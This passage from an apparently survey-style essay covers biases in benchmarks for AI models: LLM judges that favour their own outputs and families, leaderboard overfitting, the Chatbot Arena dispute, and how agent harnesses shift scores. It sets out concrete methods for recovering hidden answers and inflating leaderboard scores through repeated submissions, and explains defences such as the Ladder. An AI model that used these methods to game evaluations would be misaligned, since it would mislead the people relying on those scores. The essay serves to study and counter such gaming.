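| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

A more obvious calculation gives a misleading answer. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% and the other three families an average of 46.0%, so it seems to favour its own family by 16 points. The same calculation for the Yi judge gives −0.4, or no bias at all. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, and comparing results within one judge's row mixes this difference in quality with the judge's bias. Awuni and colleagues write the average result that judge j gives family c as

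P(j, c) = μ + aⱼ + b_c + γⱼ_c

where μ is the overall average, aⱼ is the judge's leniency, b_c is the family's quality as the judges see it, and γⱼ_c is the *interaction*, the extra credit that this judge gives this family. The comparison within a row contains both b and γ. Comparing different judges of the same family cancels b, and the Qwen and Yi judges then turn out to be equally biased.

The average family preference was 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. It did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for the quality ratings of two human annotators, although the annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the answers they compared. The judges also picked different winners in 55% of cases when the order of the answers changed. These cases count as ties, which can hide some family preference.

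This study gives more support to familiarity. Text from a judge's own family was much more predictable to that judge, with a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for text from other families. Including this difference in the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, since some third factor may make a text both more predictable to a judge and more likely to get a high score from it. A proper test would change how predictable a text is without changing its quality.

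Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied the same principle to newer models and to self-preference. Eight models from four families answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were unlabelled and shown in random order. The main measure was an answer's average rank from the other seven judges minus its rank from the model that wrote it. All eight judges favoured their own work, ranking their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The table shows five of the judges, with two other measures.

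| Judge | Places gained by its own answers | Its score for its own answers minus other judges' (0–5 scale) | Share of rivals it ranked below itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 looks the most biased if you count wins, but the other judges also ranked its answers first most of the time. Terra seems not to favour its own answers if you compare scores, because it scored them lower than other judges did. But it still ranked them near the top, which can happen when a judge scores everything harshly. Comparing ranks avoids this problem, but no answer can rise above first place. The other judges ranked Opus's answers about second on average, so Opus could move them up by only one place, and it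 did so almost every time. Its figure of 0.97 may therefore understate how strongly it prefers its own work.

Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on a subset of 200 questions. Hiding names therefore does little to reduce this bias, which seems to come from the answers themselves. That fits the blind experiment by Chae and colleagues, in which self-preference largely disappeared when the submissions contained none of the models' own wording.

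Because the judges all scored the same answers, differences in their scores can't come from differences in the quality of the work. But the model that wrote an answer may still be the most accurate judge of it. Sol may have given credit for something valuable in its own medical answers that seven other models missed. A blind review by doctors could settle this, but Ansari and colleagues have not finished it.

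Not all judges favour themselves. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paired answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored almost equally, and measured how often each of 20 other models chose its own. The baseline was how often the same model chose a given answer when neither answer in the pair was its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no clear bias either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against 42%. This baseline doesn't compare different judges of the same answer, so if every judge except GPT-5 and Gemini disliked Claude's style, Claude would appear biased against itself.

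High win rates for a judge's own work are therefore not evidence of bias, and with these controls the evidence does not support the claim that all LLM judges favour themselves. Studies with and without answer keys still support the narrower claim that many judges do, some of them strongly. Judges' preference for work from their own model family also remains after these controls, but the best evidence for it comes from four older families.

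### Panels of several families

An operator can reduce this bias by adding judges from other families. Suppose a panel has one judge from each of Awuni and colleagues' four families and averages their verdicts. A family's bonus from its own judge then falls from 6.7 points to about 1.7. Since all four families get a bonus, most of it cancels out when they are compared. A model from a fifth family gets no bonus, so it is still at a disadvantage.

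In this study, a panel in which one judge came from the same family as one of the two competitors disagreed with the verdict of all four judges in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference may not explain all of these disagreements, because judges also differ in their other preferences and in how much the order of the answers affects them.

Pombal and colleagues tested a panel made up of the largest judge from each of five families, with a majority vote deciding whether each criterion was met. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's work and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, where there was less bias to remove, none of the changes was statistically significant.

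The remaining 4.2 is probably not all self-preference. GPT-5 has one vote in five, so its failed answers can pass only if at least two other judges also miss the failure. Pombal and colleagues found that the five judges tended to make the same mistakes, even on software tests that every model had failed. The panel still overrated GPT-5 partly because the other judges missed its mistakes too.

Mixing model families also cannot remove biases that all the judges share, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out. A preference for long answers may be one such bias. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average, although some of the extra length may have been useful detail.

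Changing the judge's instructions is cheaper than adding judges, but it does not always reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues asked judges with a strong bias to choose between two answers on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. But Ansari and colleagues found almost the same self-preference with a detailed rubric as without one, and Pombal and colleagues found that telling GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason for longer did not reduce it.

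An operator might also bar judges from scoring their own family's work, but this can break Kang's condition if the submissions are texts. Suppose the operator drops the Claude judge whenever the entry form says that Claude wrote the text. The same text would then get a different panel depending on whether Claude's developers or somebody else submitted it. Using the same judges for everyone, all from families that have not entered, avoids this problem as long as such judges are available. Wataoka and colleagues suggest instead giving a judge less weight on texts that are unusually predictable to it. They did not test this, but it would be method-blind because the weights would depend only on the text.

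## Repeated submissions and unequal access

An operator can hide every label, use the same judges for everyone and still publish misleading scores, because developers learn from the scores themselves. *Adaptive querying* means choosing each submission based on earlier scores. If the hidden questions never change, every score reveals a little about their answers. A developer who submits often enough can then do well on those questions without getting better at the task, which statisticians call *overfitting* to the test set.

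### Fixed questions and fresh questions

Suppose a contest has 100 hidden questions with four options each, and entrants send in lists of answers. One entrant answers A to everything and scores 24, then changes only question 17 to B. If the score rises to 25, the right answer is B. If it falls to 23, the right answer is A, and if it stays at 24, one more submission shows whether it is C or D. Repeating this for every question reveals all the answers in at most 201 submissions, and the next submission scores 100.

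Like any reused test set, this one is still method-blind for accuracy on its own 100 questions, but the entrant's scores no longer measure how well it would do on other questions of the same kind. If the operator draws new questions for each submission, as Kang assumes for panels, a rise from 24 to 25 doesn't help the entrant, because question 17 won't appear again.

Fresh questions are expensive, and scores on different sets of questions are harder to compare because one set may be easier. Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests, compromises by splitting the hidden data in two. It uses one part to score the public leaderboard throughout the contest and the other to determine the final ranking.

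### Combining random guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a reused test set that needs only random guesses. In a slightly stronger version, the entrant submits k lists of random answers to n yes-or-no questions. Each list gets about half the questions right, with a standard error of 1/(2√n), or half a percentage point for 10,000 questions.

The entrant then reverses every answer in the lists that scored below half, which turns 49.4% into 50.6%. All the lists are now at or above half. On average a bell-curve value lies √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its centre, so the average list is now right with probability

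1/2 + √(2/π) × 1/(2√n) = 1/2 + 1/√(2πn)

which is 50.4% for 10,000 questions. Finally, the entrant answers each question by a majority vote of the k lists. The number of correct votes on a question exceeds k/2 by k/√(2πn) on average, and its standard deviation is about √k/2. Dividing the first by the second puts the average √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations above the halfway mark. The bell curve has a height of 1/√(2π) at its centre, so for small advantages

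chance that the majority is right ≈ 1/2 + √(2k/(πn)) × 1/√(2π) = 1/2 + √(k/n)/π

With 500 lists and 10,000 questions, the apparent gain is √0.05/π, or about 7 points. The combined list scores 57% on the benchmark but would score 50% on any other questions. Picking the best of the 500 lists would give about 51.5%, and using 500 submissions to test answers one at a time would give about 52.5%.

Blum and Hardt's own version of the attack discards the poor lists instead of reversing them, and its gain also grows with √(k/n). They simulated a contest with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final list scored much better than chance on the leaderboard but only at chance on the other 8,000 answers. The entrant did not need to know which answers determined the public score. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places gave no real protection, because the attack works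 as long as the rounding is finer than about 1/√n, which is 0.016 here.

The attack is weaker on questions with many possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives limits on how much the attack can raise a score, and these limits depend on the number of possible answers.

### Publishing the best of twenty

A laboratory can also get an inflated score without learning anything about the questions, by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the highest score. Suppose it tests 20 variants on 1,000 questions, and each variant would get 70% right in the long run. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/1000), or 1.45 percentage points. If the errors are independent and approximately normal, the highest of the 20 scores averages 1.87 standard errors above 70%, so the laboratory can expect to publish 72.7%.

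The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, averaging 0.56 standard errors for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. It is smaller when the variants are similar, because they tend to get the same questions right. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the excess is half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated, because it is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75).

Real variants usually differ in quality, so the winner is probably better than the average variant. If true quality varies among the 20 variants as much as the noise does, the winner scores 2.6 standard errors above the average, and half of that lead is real. Choosing a model by its score is therefore sensible, but publishing the winning score as if it came from a single test is a mistake. The laboratory can avoid this mistake by testing the winner again on new questions.

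### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed an algorithm, the Ladder, that limits how much a leaderboard reveals. It works with error rates, so lower is better, and it needs a step size η chosen in advance. For each entrant:

1. The operator calculates the new submission's error rate on the hidden test set.
2. If this is lower than the entrant's published best by more than η, the operator rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new best.
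3. Otherwise the operator publishes the old best again.

The table shows five rounds with a step size of one percentage point.

| Round | Error rate on the hidden test | Needed for a new best | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | Any score | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | Below 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.3% | Below 29% | 28% |
| 4 | 27.4% | Below 27% | 28% |
| 5 | 26.8% | Below 27% | 27% |

In round 4 the entrant has improved by nearly a point but sees no change in the reported score. This is a drawback of the method, but hiding small improvements also stops random guessing from working. Even if the operator required no margin, only about seven of 500 random lists would beat every list before them, so the guesser has very few useful lists to combine.

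Blum and Hardt prove their bound by counting the possible histories of feedback. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so an entrant can set only about 1/η new bests, and learns only the rounds in which they occur and the published values. This limits the number of histories, and therefore the number of submissions that any one strategy could produce. The usual statistical bound can then cover all of those submissions at once. With a well-chosen η, the leaderboard's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On a test with 10,000 questions, going from 50 to 5,000 submissions raises this limit on the error by about a tenth, whereas the majority-vote attack on an ordinary leaderboard gains about 2 points with 50 submissions and 21 with 5,000.

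The guarantee is weak on small tests. For 10,000 questions and 500 submissions, it allows an error of more than ten points, which is larger than the 7-point gain from the attack itself. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the guarantee's rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness. In Blum and Hardt's experiments, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. They used a version that sets its own step size and accepts a submission only if it beats the old best by more than one standard error of the difference. Even against an attack adapted to it, the Ladder's error was no larger than the gain expected by chance from the best of k random lists.

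Scores under the Ladder still depend on how an entrant queries the benchmark, because earlier submissions affect the reported score. This entrant sees 28% for the round-4 submission, but a newcomer who submitted the same thing as a first attempt would see 27%. The operator gives up an accurate score for each submission in order to keep an accurate record of the best one.

It also relies on each entrant having only one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test set needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if an entrant has ten accounts, the test set must be ten times as large.

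This problem also arises when AI agents revise themselves and check each revision on the same benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a system, REUSE, that tells the agent only whether it may adopt a revision. REUSE divides an allowance for mistakes among all possible sequences of yes-or-no answers, so each test remains valid whatever the earlier answers were.

### How much overfitting occurred in practice

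ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, has a test set of 50,000 pictures on which researchers have reported hundreds of results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, by closely following the original procedures. Models did worse on the new pictures, but later models lost the least, and each point gained on an old test set corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new one. Overfitting should have hurt later models most, because their developers had had longer to adapt to the old test sets. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new pictures were slightly harder.

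Kaggle's split data allow a more direct check, because an entrant who has overfitted the public part should drop in the final ranking. Researchers compared the two rankings across many kinds of contest and were somewhat surprised to find little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt found the same in a contest to predict the quality of photographs, which had 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. The leading entries did slightly better on the private data than on the public data, and rerunning the contest with the Ladder hardly changed the top ten.

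Several things may explain why so much reuse did so little harm. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old best are in effect following the Ladder on their own initiative. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to the similarity between models, which reduces the gain from choosing among them, as in the example of the 20 variants. ImageNet's large number of answer classes probably helped too.

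Another explanation concerns how much information about the test a developer could have built into a model. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which examines AI agents that do machine-learning research, describes a measure of this by Arora and Zhang. The measure is the number of bits needed to describe the model to a referee who knows the field but has seen nothing that could have leaked from the test. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰ models that a 100-bit description can specify, so with 50,000 test questions the standard bound limits overfitting to less than 3 percentage points with 95% confidence.

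These reassurances apply less well to language models. Their benchmarks often cover many tasks, which users may weigh differently. A submission that sets no record overall may still set one for users who care mostly about mathematics, so a leaderboard that shows the best result under every weighting can leak information in every round. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that this weakens the explanation based on clear improvements. It also reports deliberate attacks on four such benchmarks. One attack on the Open LLM benchmark opened a leaderboard gap of 11.93 percentage points, measured at the 90th percentile. These results show that such attacks are possible, but they are not evidence that developers have carried them out.

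Moritz Hardt's view has changed accordingly. In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers put test sets on the internet against statisticians' advice to lock them away, and the field still progressed. Hardt attributes this to model rankings, which carry over from one dataset to another although accuracy figures don't. He doubts that this will last, because language models train on much of the web, so one may just have been better prepared for the test, and because adding weak models to a benchmark with many tasks can change the order at the top. For the first problem, he recommends training every model on the same task data before testing it. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarises his view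 of benchmarking as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's visitors bring their own questions, so there is no answer key to reconstruct. Companies can still select among variants of a model, because they can release one and keep the other scores private. Singh and colleagues argue that a few companies did this on a large scale. From January to March 2025, the researchers sampled contests on the site and traced unreleased models to their makers. Meta had 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on the site's leaderboard for images. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

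Singh and colleagues tested the effect of repeated submissions by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names without telling the operators. One entry scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The operators, who now call the site Arena, replied that the confidence intervals of the identical entries overlap. They are right that the gap between the scores is no sign of unfair marking. The intervals extend about 21 points either side, so if they are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. Two identical models would then differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But the same noise means that a developer can get a higher score by submitting many entries and keeping the best. The best of 20 identical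 entries would score about 20 points too high on average, more than enough to pass the four models that ranked between the identical entries.

The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle the question, because their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objects that the simulated gain depends on a spread that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the excess disappears as new votes arrive. New votes do dilute the bias. If a model's score were 20 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 3,000 would reduce the excess to about 5, though the headlines may have reported the early score.

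Arena also defends selection itself, arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. In its first response, Arena said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed with this response because he thought it did not address the problem that a company can test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest.

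A further problem with Llama 4 was that Meta entered an experimental version customised to please human voters. Even if the votes were fair, the score was for a different version from the one people could download. Arena said afterwards that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It then added the public version and tightened its rules.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as of April 30, 2026, still allows every company to test several private variants if Arena has room. Arena tests each under an anonymous label, usually until it has at least 1,000 votes, and reports the result only to the company. The company may withdraw a private variant at any time, but once Arena starts testing a public model, it will finish the test and publish the score. If a company tested a model privately before releasing it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes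 have come in. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by setting a fixed limit on private variants, for example three at a time, and publishing every score.

### When unequal access breaks blindness

Selection is compatible with method-blind evaluation, because the same rule can apply to all 27 scores. This is true even if only some companies know they may test privately, although those companies then have a large advantage. Whether only some companies knew is disputed. Arena says that any company could submit variants and that it helped Cohere, where several of the paper's authors work, test nine unreleased models in early 2025.

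Singh and colleagues measured unequal sampling by the share of each day's contests in which a model took part. The highest share for a model from Google or OpenAI was 34%, and the highest for one from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. At those rates the Reka model collects about a tenth as many votes a day, so its rating is about three times as uncertain. If the operator sets the rate according to who made a model, the same model gets a different distribution of scores depending on who enters it, so the benchmark is not method-blind.

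Arena says it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give visitors a better experience. If so, how often a model is shown depends on its quality, which the definition permits. The 2026 rules make the chance of selection "typically uniform", with adjustments, and Arena reweights the votes so that unequal rates don't bias the ratings. Reweighting can correct an average, but a rarely shown model still has fewer votes. An undated version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also covers tests of agents and no longer lists showing new or leading models more often as an example of an adjustment.

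More contests also bring a company more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9%, but most of this disagreement is about which models count as open, since the two open groups together come to 38.6%. Entering more variants increases a company's share. When Singh and colleagues increased their variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

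To test whether such data help, Singh and colleagues trained models with different proportions of them. Raising the proportion from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena responds that the result doesn't carry over to human voters because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that training for one test improves scores on the other as much.

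Training on this data is consistent with method-blindness, because the trained model is the submission. However, access to the data violates the assumption that submitters see only aggregate scores. When Arena tests companies' unreleased models, it gives the companies conversations as well as scores, and the 2026 rules continue this practice.

Publishing the number of private variants would let readers correct for much of the bias from selecting the best score. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about two standard errors too high, and readers could subtract that amount. Arena doesn't require companies to disclose the number, so readers of its leaderboard can't tell whether a new model's score is the only one its maker received or the best of thirty.

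## Harnesses and computing resources that differ between the systems compared

Even if two companies each submit one model once to the same benchmark, their scores may not be comparable, because an agent's score also depends on the software and machines that run the model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of repairing software, runs most Claude and GPT models in their developers' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. It runs Gemini and the open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness. The benchmark therefore reports each score for a combination of model, harness and effort setting. Vats and Golev (2026) observe in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that public leaderboards for coding agents typically rank entries by model name instead.

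### What a harness does during a test

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) describes a harness as three procedures that run in a loop. The first assembles the model's next input, which includes its instructions, the list of tools and the history of the attempt. The model then outputs an action, such as a command to open a file. The second procedure carries out the action and records the result, and the third determines whether to stop.

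Each of a harness's procedures can change the score. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, an open-source harness. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. When the history grows too long for the model, Claude Code summarises it and continues, but mini-SWE-agent stops. When a reply reaches the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to go on, while OpenCode ends the attempt. On one set of tasks with the model Qwen3.8-27B, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed.

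When each developer supplies its own harness, part of the protocol depends on who submits the model. If the operator reports the results as scores for the model alone, the evaluation fails Kang's condition, as it did when OpenAI and ARC Prize tested the same model in different harnesses.

### Splitting a score into model, harness and interaction

To measure how much the harness matters, testers can run every model in every harness several times. Wang and colleagues write the average score of model m in harness h on run s as

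yₘₕₛ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕₛ

This is Awuni and colleagues' formula with models and harnesses in place of judges and model families, plus a term for reruns. The model effect αₘ is the difference between a model's average score and the overall average μ, and the harness effect βₕ is the same difference for a harness. The interaction γₘₕ is positive when a model and harness together score higher on average than the sum of μ and their two effects. The rerun term ε is the difference between the score from one run and the pair's average.

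An invented example shows why the interaction needs its own term.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Model Y | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both harnesses average 50, so the harness effect is zero. But X leads by 20 points in harness 1 and ties in harness 2. Based on the averages alone, X should score 55 in harness 1, but it scores 60, an interaction of +5. The interactions in the other three cells are also 5 points in size. The squared terms, summed over the four cells, are 100 for the model, 0 for the harness and 100 for the interaction, so the model and the interaction each account for half the variation.

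Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They kept the computers, time limits and tasks the same. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness and its interaction with the model for 12% each, or 24% together, and differences between runs for 18%.

The shares varied by type of task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the harness and its interaction accounted for 40%. On data-processing tasks, which the agents rarely completed, differences between runs accounted for 40% and the model for 36%.

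These percentages also depend on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. If the five models were nearly equal in ability, the choice of model would account for little of the variation in scores. On the patient histories, the choice of model affected scores more than the choice of harness when all five models were included, but less when only the three main ones were.

Much of the harness's effect on scores came from whether the agent answered at all. On questions that a model answered in every harness, scores differed between harnesses by only 0.02 to 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in eight of ten combinations of model and task type. The share of questions answered differed between harnesses by as much as 54 percentage points. In one case, the ZeroClaw harness ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations.

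Wang and colleagues also built their own harness and switched off one feature at a time. Without a displayed plan, GPT-OSS-120B's score on hospital web tasks fell from 0.18 to about zero, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's stayed the same on average. The effect of displaying a plan therefore depended on the model. Without summaries of old history, both models did much worse on those tasks because the history overflowed in most attempts.

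### Evidence for large effects

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported shifts of up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking and up to 11 points for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified. Later studies have found larger gaps.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating business records. Programs checked the finished files and gave partial credit. For nine models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose.

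The gap arose partly because Qwen kept calling file-reading tools that Goose doesn't have, while other models read the files through Goose's command line. But Qwen made these calls on only 33 of the 261 tasks that the researchers inspected, so the missing tools cannot explain the whole gap. In other attempts with Goose, Qwen reached the right decisions but then kept reconsidering the details without writing anything down.

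Changing the harness can also change which of two models scores higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 8.7 points higher than Kimi-K3 in Claude Code but 2.9 points lower in OpenClaw. *When Agents Fail* (2026) likewise found that model rankings within a benchmark can reverse when the harness changes.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses with three models on 350 software repairs, and averaged three runs of each pairing. The best and worst harnesses were 24.3 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 points apart with each of the other two models. One harness, Hermes Agent, came first with all three. Applied to these averages, the formula attributes about 77% of the variation to the model, 18% to the harness and 5% to the interaction, which here includes any remaining noise. The harness had a larger share than the interaction because some harnesses were better or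 worse with every model. In the medical study, the two shares were equal.

Zheng and colleagues also found that scores depend heavily on how the harness connects to the benchmark. With the same model, OpenClaw solved 19.3% of the tasks through a bare connection and 71.2% through a full one. The bare connection required the model to write its changes as a patch, a text format in which one wrong line number can make the whole file unusable. The evaluator couldn't apply 69% of these patches. With the full connection, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's software produced the patch.

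### Evidence for small effects

Liu and Han, of Shandong University, compared the effect of swapping the harness with that of rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Typically, 13% of tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse between two runs in the same harness, and the same percentage changed between two harnesses. When the model was changed, the outcome changed on 26% of tasks. Agents also edited nearly the same files after a harness swap as after a rerun.

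Four of the models also attempted the easier tasks, 445 of which could be scored. In eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, despite the harnesses' very different designs.

Comparing harnesses on a single run can mislead. In the first of two runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

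Liu and Han found some real harness effects. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, at least partly because it didn't continue some replies. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether models do better in their own developer's harness than in a neutral one, deepagents. Each model attempted the same 80 private tasks twice in each harness. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents.

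For Opus, the near-tie concealed opposite effects on two types of task. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points worse on 61 repairs to existing software and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. The weighted average is

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2

so a different mix of tasks could have made either harness look better. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and 19 problems is a small sample, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

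The scores also depended on how timeouts were marked. Arjmandi stopped every attempt after 20 minutes and marked whatever the agent had written by then. With Opus, the neutral harness timed out in 32 of 160 attempts, and 11 of those 32 passed anyway. Anthropic's harness timed out once. If every timeout had counted as a failure, as an earlier plan specified, the neutral harness would have scored about 43% and Anthropic's would have led by nearly 6 points.

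Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each. Scores for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap approached significance. Token use per solved task differed much more. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the Goose harness used about 28,000 tokens and OpenCode about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. Some of this difference may come from how the harnesses count tokens.

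Liu and Han found that, with GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley tested seven models with three harnesses and also found large differences in cost, but differences of only a few points in pass rates.

### Why the studies disagree

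The studies differ in several ways that could affect the size of the gaps.

| Study | Models | Harnesses | Tasks | Runs of each pairing | Gap between best and worst harness for one model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 10 | 7 | 274 | 1 | 5.0 to 39.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 | 7 | 350 | 3 | 10.2 to 24.3 |
| Liu and Han, larger task set | 4 | 3 | 445 | 1 or 2 | 1.8 to 9.2 |
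| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | 50 | 1 | 2 to 8 |
| Arjmandi | 2 | 2 per model | 80 | 2 | 1.25 for both |

The more harnesses a study compares, the larger the gap between the best and worst scores will usually be, even if all the harnesses are equally good. Suppose the scores of seven equal harnesses vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about what Bjarnason and colleagues found for repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified. The highest and lowest scores will then differ by about 4 points on average. Most of the gaps Yao and colleagues found are between 5 and 10 points and come from single runs, so chance may account for a good part of them. Chance can't account for a gap of 39 points, or for one of 24 points averaged over three runs.

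Small samples can hide real differences between harnesses. With 45 tasks, Liu and Han would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. Arjmandi's confidence interval for Opus runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points. If a study this small finds no significant effect, that is weak evidence that the harnesses are equal.

The largest gaps come from a few low-scoring harnesses. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GenericAgent and a harness evolved from it scored lowest with most models. Leaving out both reduces the gaps from 24.3 and 10.2 points to 10.3 with Qwen, 5.6 with DeepSeek and 4.4 with GLM. In Yao and colleagues' study, leaving out Goose and Nanobot reduces Qwen3.8-27B's gap from 39.2 points to 6.8. Removing the worst results always narrows a range, but most of these gaps shrink by more than half.

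Simple harnesses do not necessarily lower scores. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, and it matched Claude Code in Liu and Han's study. A poor connection to the benchmark or a mismatch with a particular model seems to lower scores more than simplicity does.

An unfamiliar harness may also affect stronger models less. Epoch AI says that harnesses matter most for weaker models. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores tended to vary less across harnesses (a correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). According to *Identical Runs, Different Results*, one study of harness components found that planning tools made weaker models more accurate but mainly saved money with stronger ones.

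The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, examined results that Ramp, a business-software company, published for 13 models. Stronger models' scores tended to drop less when the models were moved from their own harness to a generic one. General ability explained about 30% of the variation in these drops (p = 0.051).

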